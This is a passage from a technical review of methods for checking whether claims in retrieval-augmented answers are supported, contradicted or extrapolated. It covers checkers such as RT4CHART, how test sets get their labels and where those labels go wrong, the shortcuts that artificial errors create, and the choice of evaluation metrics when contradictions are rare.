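RT4CHART, the checker built by Yu and colleagues, keeps all three labels from start to finish. A language model first divides the answer into claims. A judge, by default GPT-4o mini, then compares each claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences from the source and gives a verdict for each chunk. The program combines these verdicts by a fixed rule:

- If any chunk contradicts the claim, the claim is provisionally contradicted.
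- Otherwise, if any chunk supports it, it is provisionally supported.
- If no chunk does either, it is provisionally extrapolated.

This rule lets a chunk about a different event outweigh the right one, as does keeping an entailment classifier's highest contradiction probability. RT4CHART therefore has the judge check every claim again against the whole source. If the provisional verdict was contradiction or support, the judge is also given the chunk that led to it and checks whether the surrounding text changes the verdict. If the provisional verdict was extrapolation, the judge searches the whole source without being pointed to a chunk.

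On the 408 reannotated RAGTruth answers, the second check raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, it left the overall F1 unchanged at 0.845 but raised the F1 for extrapolation by 0.205, presumably because the check can combine evidence from several chunks.

Yu and colleagues also report a separate result for contradictions on the larger set. The table compares it with RT4CHART's result for any unsupported content and with results from a single prompt that gives GPT-4o mini the full source and answer. All figures are percentages and apply to whole answers.

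| Method | Error to detect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | Any unsupported content | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 |
| RT4CHART | Contradictions | 62.9 | 40.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | Contradictions | 42.0 | 27.5 | 33.2 |

RT4CHART flagged 92% of the faulty answers but detected a contradiction in only 41% of the answers that had one. It probably still flagged many of the rest, either because the judge labeled the contradicted claim as extrapolation or because something else in the answer was unsupported.

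Checking claims one at a time did help, since the single prompt, using the same model, had a much lower F1 on contradictions. RT4CHART was also better at locating the text that refutes a claim. Its evidence overlapped with the annotators' at an F1 of 54.8%, compared with 35.7% for the single prompt, counting only the contradictions each method correctly detected.

GPT-4o mini is an old and inexpensive model, so a stronger judge might well recognize more contradictions. Yu and colleagues tried GLM-4.7, which raised recall for all unsupported content on the larger set to 0.992 but lowered precision to 0.663. They don't report a separate figure for contradictions with GLM-4.7.

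RT4CHART can miss cases where the answer turns a hedged statement in the source into a definite one, and it can wrongly flag faithful answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself. It costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini, which is cheap enough for routine audits.

### Collecting evidence for and against a claim

Jenkins and Cardei's method returns possible supporting and refuting passages in separate sets, so a person can read both before deciding.

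An entailment classifier gives each retrieved passage r a probability p⁺ of supporting the claim c and a probability p⁻ of contradicting it. The two sets are

- E⁺(c) = {r : 1 − p⁺(c, r) ≤ τ⁺}
- E⁻(c) = {r : 1 − p⁻(c, r) ≤ τ⁻}

The thresholds τ⁺ and τ⁻ come from labeled examples by conformal prediction, the method that Sinha used to limit misses. To set τ⁺, the program takes n claims with known supporting passages and records the lowest value of 1 − p⁺ among those passages for each claim. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest, and τ⁺ is the value in position

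k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable rate of misses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 claims and α = 0.10, τ⁺ is the 90th value. The other threshold is set in the same way from refuting passages.

For a new claim, there is then at least a 90% probability that the support set contains a passage that really supports it. This guarantee holds only if the search found a supporting passage and the new claims come from the same kind of data as the labeled ones. It holds even with a poor classifier, but the sets then tend to be larger and contain more irrelevant passages.

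The program can also turn the sets into a verdict. If only one set contains passages, it picks that side. If both do, it picks the side with the higher probability. If both are empty, it abstains, which is the closest equivalent to "extrapolated".

Jenkins and Cardei tested the method on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a data set that pairs claims with different revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs. With a target of 90%, the support set contained a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and the refutation set contained a refuting passage for 92.9%. The support sets had 3.26 passages on average, fewer than half of which supported the claim.

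As in the coronavirus example, 1,196 of the 2,000 claims had evidence on both sides. The program abstained on only 0.4% of all claims, because its rule chooses the stronger side even when the difference is tiny. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know that the sources disagreed.

FEVER is a better test of the verdicts because its three labels are about equally common. On 1,500 FEVER claims, the two-sided method gave the right verdict for 80.2%, compared with 80.5% when using only the strongest single passage. A version that looked only for support reached 57.7%, since it could never return "refuted". Looking for contradictions therefore improved accuracy, but calibrating the two sets did not.

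The method did much worse in a small trial with a complete system. Jenkins and Cardei turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, had a search program retrieve passages, and had a language model write answers and split them into 194 claims. The retrieved passages neither supported nor refuted 142 of these claims. The method should have abstained on all 142 but never did.

The threshold probably explains much of this failure. On VitaminC, τ⁺ was 0.918, so a passage needed a support probability of only 0.082 to enter the support set, compared with 0.595 on FEVER, where τ⁺ was 0.405. The low cutoff on VitaminC helps keep true evidence in the set but also admits irrelevant passages, so the sets are almost never both empty. VitaminC's test claims always had evidence on at least one side, so the test did not penalize the low cutoff.

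The trial was also unusual because 170 of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context. An entailment classifier may handle these badly, since no single passage can show that all the others lack something. A company using the method should calibrate it on its own documents, and its tests of the verdicts should include claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. Until the verdicts are reliable, the two sets are more useful as material for a person to read.

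### Signals from the answering model

The checkers above need only the text of the source and the answer. Some other methods use information from inside a language model, ideally the one that wrote the answer.

One possibility is to measure how much the passage affects the probability of a sentence. Let P(s | D, q) be the probability that the model gives sentence s after the question q and the passage D, and P(s | q) the probability without the passage. The sentence's sensitivity to the passage is

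C(s) = log P(s | D, q) − log P(s | q)

C is positive if the passage made the sentence more likely, zero if it made no difference, and negative if it made the sentence less likely. The following probabilities are invented and apply only to the decisive word or number.

| What the model writes | With the passage | Without it | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120 adults", read correctly from the passage | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
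| "210 adults", misread from the passage | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| "opened in 1988", remembered from training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
| "water is odorless", although the passage gives it a smell | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

The method is best suited to additions from memory, such as the opening year, because the passage has no effect on them. It could also reveal contradictions in which memory overrides the passage, as in the last row. But it can't detect the misreading, because the passage led the model to write "210", so the claim looks almost the same as one based on a correct reading.

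The score would also produce false alarms. If the model already gives a high probability to the trial having 120 adults, the passage barely changes that probability, and a supported claim scores near zero. A low score is therefore evidence that the model did not rely on the passage, but it doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim.

A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If h is the vector of activations at some point in the answer, a simple probe calculates

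P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training on labeled answers determines the weights w and the constant b. A probe could have three outputs if its training labels separated contradicted from extrapolated claims. With only two labels, it learns whatever distinguishes supported claims from the rest.

A probe's weights are specific to one model, because another model represents the same text with different numbers. Even within one model, a probe trained on invented biographies might learn to recognize unfamiliar names, which would not help it find a wrong number in a summary. A good result on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on another.

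*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* tested two methods of this general kind on VeriGray. LLM-Check calculates one score from a model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, and another from its hidden states, the activations passed between layers. It compares each score with a fixed threshold. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) estimates uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a claim.

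| Method | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check, attention | 54.9% | 19.2% | 44.3% |
| LLM-Check, hidden states | 55.0% | 18.4% | 56.1% |
| CCP | 58.1% | 22.1% | 46.7% |

About 16% of the sentences in this comparison were unfaithful, so flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 16%. LLM-Check had only slightly higher precision, and CCP was not much more useful.

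The test was harder for LLM-Check than its intended use. The researchers ran it with Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, on summaries written by other models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The activations therefore showed what happened inside a model reading the summary, not inside the one that wrote it. A closed model's developers could examine its activations, but outside users usually can't.

These scores and thresholds did not carry over well to VeriGray, but a probe trained on the answering model itself might still work. The comparison merged contradictions with additions, so it doesn't show whether internal signals can distinguish them. Testing that would require a model's own answers with each kind of error labeled separately, including contradictions from misreading the passage and those from ignoring it.

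## How test sets get their labels

Testing whether a checker can tell contradictions from additions requires correctly labeled claims. Either people read the passages and label the claims, or researchers create errors of a known kind. Both methods produce some wrong labels, so a checker can be marked wrong when its verdict is correct.

### Choices in an annotation scheme

Test set designers first decide whether annotators will judge whole answers, sentences, claims, or spans, which are marked stretches of text. They also choose the labels, the annotators, how much outside knowledge to allow, and how to settle disagreements. The table compares four sets labelled by people.

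| Test set | Unit | Outside knowledge | Annotators | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues | Span | Counts as an error, with an extra mark if it may be true | Two hired annotators per answer | Third review if the two differ considerably |
| FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues | Span | "Benign" if a reader would accept it | Graduate students | "Questionable" label |
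| VeriGray, from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* | Sentence | Separate class, with a web page as proof | Two graduate students | Further review; several labels if there are several readings |
| QASemConsistency, by Cattan and colleagues | Question-answer pair | Common knowledge may supply a missing step | Three crowd workers | Majority vote |

The rule on outside knowledge can by itself change a claim's label. Cattan and colleagues accept a claim if the passage and common knowledge together entail it, but not if common knowledge alone does. In their example, a passage says that boiling water spilled on Max's hand. This supports the claim that water over 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand, because readers know that water boils at 100 degrees. The claim that water boils at 100 degrees is not counted as supported, because it follows from common knowledge alone. Annotators could look up difficult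 terms on the web, but could not use it to confirm facts.

In the running example, an annotator following this rule would probably label the claim "The drug was tested on people with a neurological disorder" as supported, since looking up "migraine" only explains a term. A RAGTruth annotator would probably mark "neurological disorder" as baseless, with the extra mark for information that may be true. The same claim would then be supported in one test set and extrapolated in the other, although neither annotator made a mistake.

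The error rate also depends on the unit being labeled. An annotator who judges whole sentences would record one contradiction for "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine", which gives an error rate of 100%. If the sentence is split into question-answer pairs, two parts are supported (who did the testing and what they tested) and one is unsupported (whom they tested it in), so the error rate is 33%.

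Small units seem to help annotators agree. Cattan and colleagues report a κ of 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the type of text, while earlier projects reached 0.58 for sentences and 0.35 for single tokens. Cattan and colleagues took 74 of their news summaries from the token project and reached a κ of 0.72 on them, so the comparison with tokens is fairly direct.

Judging one relation at a time also exposed errors that the earlier annotators had missed. They had passed 10 of the 74 summaries in which the new annotators found something unsupported. On review, 7 of the 10 did contain an error, 2 could be read either way, and 1 was a mistake by the new annotators. According to one of the 7 summaries, the United States suspended talks meant "to try to broker" an end to hostilities in Syria. In the article, the talks were meant to sustain an existing truce.

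This labeling takes more work, because there are an average of 6.3 pairs per sentence and three people judge each pair. Each pair could get only one of two labels, so the high κ doesn't show that people agree equally well on whether an unsupported claim is contradicted or extrapolated.

### RAGTruth and FaithBench

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models and had annotators mark the errors in all 17,790 answers. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They sorted each marked span into one of four types: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information.

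| Task | Answers | Answers with an error | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from web passages | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Describing businesses from structured records | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| Summarizing news | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

Baseless spans were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions. The overall figures depend heavily on one task and a few models. Descriptions of restaurants and bars account for 65% of the spans, and four open models from 2023 (three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model) produced 93% of the spans. GPT-4 produced only 485. Current models may well make different errors, but researchers still use the set. Jia and colleagues tested their checker on it in September 2026.

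In 91.8% of cases, the two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error, and in 78.8% they agreed on the spans. If each flagged about 43% of the answers, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, so the first figure corresponds to a κ of about 0.83. That is high, but κ measures only agreement, and both annotators can overlook the same error.

Some of the errors are easy to overlook. In one example, a passage on pregnancy scans recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and adds that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", but the passage gives that range for the scans in general.

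FaithBench is much smaller, with 75 articles and ten summaries of each, written by models from eight families. Its annotators agreed poorly on the benign label. The articles came from a public leaderboard, and according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the researchers picked those on which automatic detectors disagreed most often.

This selection makes the detectors look worse than they are on ordinary text. Bao and colleagues report that detectors reach only about 50% accuracy on FaithBench. But if two of four detectors flag a summary and the other two pass it, half are right whatever the correct label is, so a set of such cases would give those four an average accuracy of 50% however well they did elsewhere. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings don't carry over to easier samples. VeriGray takes its documents from FaithBench, so its error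 rates also come from harder-than-usual articles.

### The errors RAGTruth's annotators missed

Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test portion. A language model first labelled every answer, and its label differed from the original annotation for 1,546 (58%). Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each of those answers and resolved disagreements by discussion.

The people who relabeled the test set found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had left unmarked. By their count, the new labels include 1.68 times as many faulty answers and 3.1 times as many faulty spans as the old ones. If they removed few of the old labels, the original annotators had missed about 40% of the faulty answers and two thirds of the faulty spans.

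| Pattern | New spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (38.6%) | Turkey is the "easiest" place from which to enter Syria in the source, but a "common route" in the answer |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 (25.4%) | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the answer gives 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (17.5%) | A tentative discussion of whether a fraternity could sue a magazine becomes a settled conclusion |
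| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 (8.1%) | A plaintiff called Joe Doe becomes John Doe |
| Other | 366 (10.3%) | |

More than half of the new spans are generalizations or inferences, most of which would count as extrapolated. Numeric errors and errors from prior knowledge make up another third and are mostly contradictions. The claims in both groups stay close to the source's wording, which is probably why the first annotators missed them.

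The 40% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers reviewed only a random sample of 70 of the 1,129 answers on which the language model and the original annotation agreed. The labels in that sample were more than 98% accurate, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of several percent. Some of the new marks also reflect a stricter standard, since an annotator could reasonably have accepted "common route" as a loose paraphrase. The researchers used the new labels to test their own checker, RT4CHART, and a strict standard favors it because it flags a lot.

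Two reviews of the same data set can differ widely. The other reannotation, RAGTruth++, increased the number of marked spans in 408 answers tenfold, compared with about threefold here. It left out the business descriptions, where the original annotators had already marked many errors, and its annotators reviewed every answer.

### Using disagreement to find bad labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 14 data sets at once, RAGTruth among them. They first had a language model read each claim without its document and discarded those that no one could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" is. That removed about 42% of the examples. After dropping near-copies of the source and balancing the labels, they had 1,749 examples left. They then searched for doubtful labels in three steps:

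1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the official label.
2. Three further judges rated the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only examples with an explanation that passed all three went on, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and decided whether the model's reasoning was right and whether anything was debatable.

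Of the 344 examples that were reread, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were model errors. The mislabeled and ambiguous examples make up about 16% of all 1,749. That is a minimum, because nobody reread the other 1,405, and the method could not detect a wrong label that all four models agreed with.

The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples in the first round. Seo and colleagues went back over the disagreements to remove slips, and sorted the cases that remained ambiguous by their main cause:

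- In 37.7%, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example because it gave only part of a person's name.
- In 29.6%, the wording had several meanings or was vague.
- In 20.1%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that the Red Devils are Manchester United.
- In 10.1%, it depended on how precisely a number had to match, as with 1,000 and 1,000.3.
- The other 2.5% had other causes.

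Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. The table gives the macro-F1 and rank, out of nine, of the five checkers that scored highest before the cleanup.

| Checker | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
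| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

In the original scores, MiniCheck, the small trained verifier, was slightly ahead of o1, but it ended up 4.2 points behind. Someone choosing a checker from the original scores would have wrongly concluded that MiniCheck was the better of the two.

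The selection method may exaggerate this change. An example could count as mislabelled or ambiguous only if a language model had disagreed with its official label. Other language models are likely to disagree with the same labels, so removing or correcting them raises those models' scores more than MiniCheck's. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find the doubtful examples out of the ranking, but the remaining models probably judge some examples the same way. The selection method also helps explain the very low scores on ambiguous examples, where the official labels still counted as correct. A score of 9.4 is far worse than guessing, as one would expect for examples chosen because models disagreed with the label.

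The corrections don't all go in the same direction as those in RAGTruth. In one set of news summaries, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the cleanup. In the sample of 100 from RAGTruth, 50 were labelled supported both before and after. The difference from the findings of Yu and colleagues may come partly from whether single sentences or whole answers are checked. If annotators missed an error in 5% of sentences, independently from one sentence to the next, about 40% of ten-sentence answers would contain a missed error, compared with 5% of single sentences.

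Seo and colleagues merged contradictions with other unsupported claims, so all of these labels were either supported or unsupported. The 16% therefore doesn't include claims given the wrong kind of unsupported label, such as the inconsistent ones in the SciHal competition.

### When people go on disagreeing

People often disagree about whether one text follows from another for reasons other than carelessness, so more annotators and a majority vote may not resolve the disagreement. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that many disagreements persisted as more ratings were collected and as the amount of context people saw varied. The uncertainty of the entailment models of the time did not match the disagreement among people, so a 50/50 split in a model's probabilities did not indicate that people were split.

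Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that models should have to predict the full distribution of human judgments. A single label can hide disagreement among annotators. In an invented example, ten annotators judge the answer "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults". Three accept it as a fair report, six label it extrapolated, and one, who takes it to mean all adults, labels it contradicted. A majority vote records "extrapolated", the same result as if all ten had chosen that label.

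Suppose that checker A gives the three labels probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and checker B gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. One common way to score such probabilities is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the checker's probability for it. Lower is better. If the test set keeps only the majority label, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.02, so B looks far better. If it keeps all ten votes, A scores 0.90 and B scores 1.85. The single label rewards B for a certainty that the annotators didn't have.

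Keeping all the votes has drawbacks. Careful projects usually have three annotators, who can only produce vote shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a useful distribution takes more people. Some votes are also mistakes. If an annotator misreads 210 as 120, recording that vote as another interpretation makes an easy claim look disputed.

A reasonable compromise is to correct annotators' mistakes first, then keep every label that someone still defends. VeriGray comes close to this and also requires annotators to give evidence for their labels, which makes mistakes easier to tell from real disagreement. A test set can record that disagreement, even though a system that must act on a claim still needs a single verdict.

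### Making errors to order

Labelling by hand is slow. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example. Contradictions are also rare in natural answers, so annotators read a lot of text to find a few. Artificial errors avoid both problems because whoever creates an error already has its label.

Yue and colleagues started from question-answering data in which each question has a short answer and a passage that contains it. They used ChatGPT to turn the short answers into sentences. They kept the original combinations of question, answer and passage as supported examples, and changed one part to create each kind of error. In their example, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, the answer is Paul, and the passage explains the phrase "thorn in the flesh".

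| Intended label | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Swap the answer | The answer names Phillip, while the passage still names Paul |
| Contradicted | Swap the name in the passage | The answer names Paul, while the passage now names John |
| Extrapolated | Swap the whole passage | The answer names Paul, while the passage is about the letter thorn in Old English |

The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that 84% matched their labels. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 71% to 92%. Some of the wrong labels came from mistakes in the original data, and others from the recipe, which sometimes produced an unsuitable replacement answer or passage. For instance, a program that searches for a passage without the word "Paul" may pick one that supports the answer in different words.

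Swapping an answer creates a contradiction only if the question has a single right answer. The Phillip example is a contradiction only because the question implies that just one apostle had a thorn in his side.

For CAQA, Hu and colleagues generated 161,174 examples from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Rick Scott, place of birth, Bloomington". They started with a question and the facts that lead to its answer, and often added a condition so that answering required several facts. They then edited the facts and had ChatGPT write them out as a short citation.

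| Label | Edit to the facts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | None | 46,157 (28.6%) |
| Partially supportive | Delete some of the facts needed | 33,933 (21.1%) |
| Contradictory | Replace the answer with something else of the same type | 43,043 (26.7%) |
| Irrelevant | Use other facts that share only the subject | 38,041 (23.6%) |

This produces far more contradictions than ordinary use does. When Hu and colleagues reviewed 234 answers from a real question-answering system, 10.7% cited contradictory evidence.

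Three of the researchers also labelled 398 CAQA examples by hand, with an inter-annotator agreement of κ = 0.780. They agreed least on the partially supportive and contradictory examples, partly because they lacked knowledge of the subject. Different checkers' scores under the human labels correlated at 0.97 with their scores under the automatic ones, which is good evidence that the automatic labels rank checkers much as people would. But the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on, which probably removed many of the doubtful examples, and a high correlation between scores doesn't show how many individual labels are right.

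### Shortcuts in artificial data

Swapping the passage often leaves one on a different topic from the claim, so a checker can recognize an extrapolation by the topic mismatch without comparing any facts. The running example illustrates this, and the table gives the share of the claim's words that appear in the passage.

| How the error arose | Claim | Passage | Shared words | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
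| Swapped answer | "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine" | The migraine passage | 9 of 10 | Contradicted |
| Swapped passage | "The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults with migraine" | "The library lends books to adults. It opens at nine." | 3 of 10 | Extrapolated |
| Natural overgeneralization | "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults" | The migraine passage | 6 of 7 | Extrapolated |

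A checker that learned to call a claim extrapolated whenever it shares few words with the passage would be right about the first two and wrong about the third. It would score very well on artificial data, but in real use it would miss the extrapolations that are hardest for readers to notice.

Some swapped passages are closer to the question than the one about the library. For most of the question-answering data, Yue and colleagues ran a keyword search and took the highest-ranked passage that did not contain the answer. That passage shares words with the question, even if its subject is different, as with the article on the letter thorn. In one of the fact-checking sets they used for training, however, the evidence for a claim labeled "not enough information" is a random sentence from another article's abstract. CAQA's irrelevant citations keep the subject of the question, so the topic is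 a weaker clue to the label.

The recipe also leaves a second clue to the label, which is whether the claim is true in the real world. A claim with a swapped answer is usually false, while a supported claim, or an extrapolated one that keeps the original answer, is usually true. A model that has memorized that the apostle was Paul could use that fact to identify the contradiction and the topic to identify the extrapolation, and so get all three labels right without checking the claim against the passage. Changing the name in the passage instead of in the claim prevents this, because the claim stays true but contradicts the passage.

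Yue and colleagues warn that their artificial errors may be too simple and uniform. Results with CAQA are consistent with that concern. After training on CAQA, the model Vicuna-13B had an F1 of 0.94 on CAQA's artificial contradictions but only 0.30 on contradictions in a set of natural answers. The natural set has only 25 contradictions, and its texts also differ in other ways, so shortcuts learned from the artificial errors may explain only part of the drop.

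Deleting a fact from the passage is a better way to make an extrapolation than replacing the passage. Without the number 120, the first sentence of the migraine passage reads "The clinic tested the drug in adults with migraine". The claim that there were 120 adults is now an extrapolation, but it still shares 9 of its 10 words with the passage, as many as the contradicted claim about 210 adults shares with the original. A checker therefore can't tell the extrapolation from the contradiction by topic or word overlap. CAQA already deletes facts to make its partially supportive examples, on which untrained checkers do worst. The method only works if readers can't work out the deleted fact from the rest of the passage. Here, they could work out the 120 if another sentence said that the 54 were 45% of the participants.

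## Choosing metrics when contradictions are rare

Even when every label in a test set is right, a single score can hide how well a checker handles contradictions, because ordinary answers contain few of them. Suppose a checker classifies 1,000 claims, of which 800 are supported, 150 extrapolated and 50 contradicted.

| True class | Verdict: supported | Verdict: extrapolated | Verdict: contradicted | Total |
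|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 760 | 35 | 5 | 800 |
| Extrapolated | 30 | 115 | 5 | 150 |
| Contradicted | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 820 | 160 | 20 | 1,000 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The correct verdicts are on the diagonal and add up to 760 + 115 + 10 = 885, so the checker is right 88.5% of the time. Yet it detects only 10 of the 50 contradictions. If it had answered "extrapolated" in all 20 cases where it answered "contradicted", its accuracy would still be 88.0%.

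### What each metric measures

For a class i, let tᵢ be the number of claims that belong to it, vᵢ the number of claims that get that verdict, and cᵢ the number that get it correctly. Then

- precision Pᵢ = cᵢ / vᵢ
- recall Rᵢ = cᵢ / tᵢ
- F1ᵢ = 2cᵢ / (vᵢ + tᵢ)

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 760/820 = 92.7% | 760/800 = 95.0% | 0.938 |
| Extrapolated | 115/160 = 71.9% | 115/150 = 76.7% | 0.742 |
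| Contradicted | 10/20 = 50.0% | 10/50 = 20.0% | 0.286 |

The usual summary scores combine these figures in different ways. N is the number of claims and K the number of classes.

| Metric | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Σcᵢ / N | 88.5% | How often is the verdict right on this mix of claims? |
| Weighted F1 | Σ(tᵢ / N) F1ᵢ | 0.88 | What is the average F1 if large classes count for more? |
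| Macro-F1 | (1/K) ΣF1ᵢ | 0.66 | What is the average F1 if every class counts equally? |
| Balanced accuracy | (1/K) ΣRᵢ | 63.9% | If someone picks a class at random and then a claim from it, how likely is a correct verdict? |

The weighted F1 is 0.88 and the macro-F1 is 0.66, mostly because contradictions carry 5% of the weight in the first and a third in the second. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and proves that an extra error can sometimes raise weighted F1. The SciHal competition used weighted F1, but the choice made little difference on the 360 claims that Galimzianova and colleagues held out. The classes there were similar in size, so the weighted F1 was 0.75 and the macro-F1 was 0.74.

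"Macro-F1" is also the name of a second formula, which averages precision and recall separately over the classes and then combines the two averages into one F1. It gives 0.67 for the invented checker, but Opitz notes that the two formulas can differ by up to 0.5. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the version in the table, because the other can give a misleadingly high score to a checker that strongly favors some verdicts. One team in a 2023 competition reported training and validating its system without knowing that the organizers used the other formula.

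### Merging the two kinds of error

The checker looks better if the test counts only supported and unsupported claims. It labels 120 of the 150 extrapolated claims and 20 of the 50 contradicted ones as either extrapolated or contradicted, so its recall on unsupported claims is 140/200, or 70%. It accepts 95% of the supported claims, so its two-class balanced accuracy is (95% + 70%)/2 = 82.5%.

The checker marked the other 30 contradictions as supported. It missed 60% of the contradictions but only 20% of the extrapolated claims, so the merged recall of 70% mostly reflects its performance on extrapolated claims. A checker that flagged 140 extrapolated claims and no contradictions would get the same 70%.

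Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, nevertheless make a good case for the two-class metric when the aim is to compare models by how often they do something wrong. If a model's true rate of unsupported claims is x, a checker with recall TPR and false-alarm rate FPR will report a rate of

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

For a model with a true rate of 20%, the invented checker reports 0.70 · 0.20 + 0.05 · 0.80 = 18%. For a second model with a true rate of 30%, it would report 24.5%. The 10-point difference between the models shrinks to 6.5 points because it is multiplied by TPR − FPR = 0.65. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a checker with a higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference.

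That argument doesn't apply to every use. In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges check 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B finds 47 with 69 false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. However, A raises 64 more false alarms than B to catch 16 more violations. Someone who has to read every flag should prefer A only if missing a violation is worse than reading four false alarms.

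### How class shares change the scores

Test sets often contain far more contradictions than ordinary answers do. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces a set of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, written like the short explanations lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. Half of the claims contradict the decision, a quarter are supported, and a quarter are extrapolations, labeled "not found". The table gives the combined verdicts of seven language models.

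| True class | Verdict: supported | Verdict: contradicted | Verdict: not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

With these class shares, about 96% of the "contradicted" verdicts are right. If the models made errors at the same rates on the invented mix of 800, 150 and 50 claims, they would give that verdict to about 71 claims, of which 47 would be contradictions, so precision would fall to 66%. Recall would stay at 94.3%, because it is calculated only from the actual contradictions.

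The models detected missing support less reliably than contradiction, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues observed with GPT-4. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write the contradictions, for example by reversing the outcome of a case or changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". Such reversals may be easier to detect than contradictions a model produces by mistake. The weakest of the seven models, Llama 3.3 70B, had an accuracy of 81%, but it accepted 48.8% of the "not found" claims and only 4.4% of the contradicted ones. Another checker could have the same accuracy but accept a larger share of contradicted claims than of "not found" ones.

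Demir and Canbaz also propose measuring the share of all unsupported claims that a model accepts as supported. By this measure, GLM-4.7 (3.97%) is slightly safer than Kimi K2 Thinking (4.36%). But the score merges the two error classes, and their test set has two contradictions for every "not found" claim. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.18% of the contradictions and 9.55% of the "not found" claims, while Kimi accepted 2.41% and 8.25%. With three extrapolated claims for every contradiction, as in the invented example, GLM-4.7 would accept about 7.5% of unsupported claims and Kimi about 6.8%, so Kimi would have the better score.

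A detector that rarely flags correct items can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. These programs check authors, titles and venues, not claims against a passage, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the good ones. In a test set where more than half of the references are bad, about 92% of its flags are correct. If 2% of references are bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, only about 16% of its flags are correct.

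### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the probability that an unsupported claim is scored as more suspicious than a supported one, avoids this dependence on how common errors are. It needs two classes and a single ranking score, so a test with three labels must merge two of them or leave one out. If the merged class has 150 extrapolated and 50 contradicted claims, the overall AUROC is three quarters of the AUROC for extrapolated claims plus one quarter of the AUROC for contradicted claims. A checker with an AUROC of 0.95 on extrapolated claims and 0.50 on contradicted ones, which is no better than guessing, would still have an overall AUROC of 0.84.

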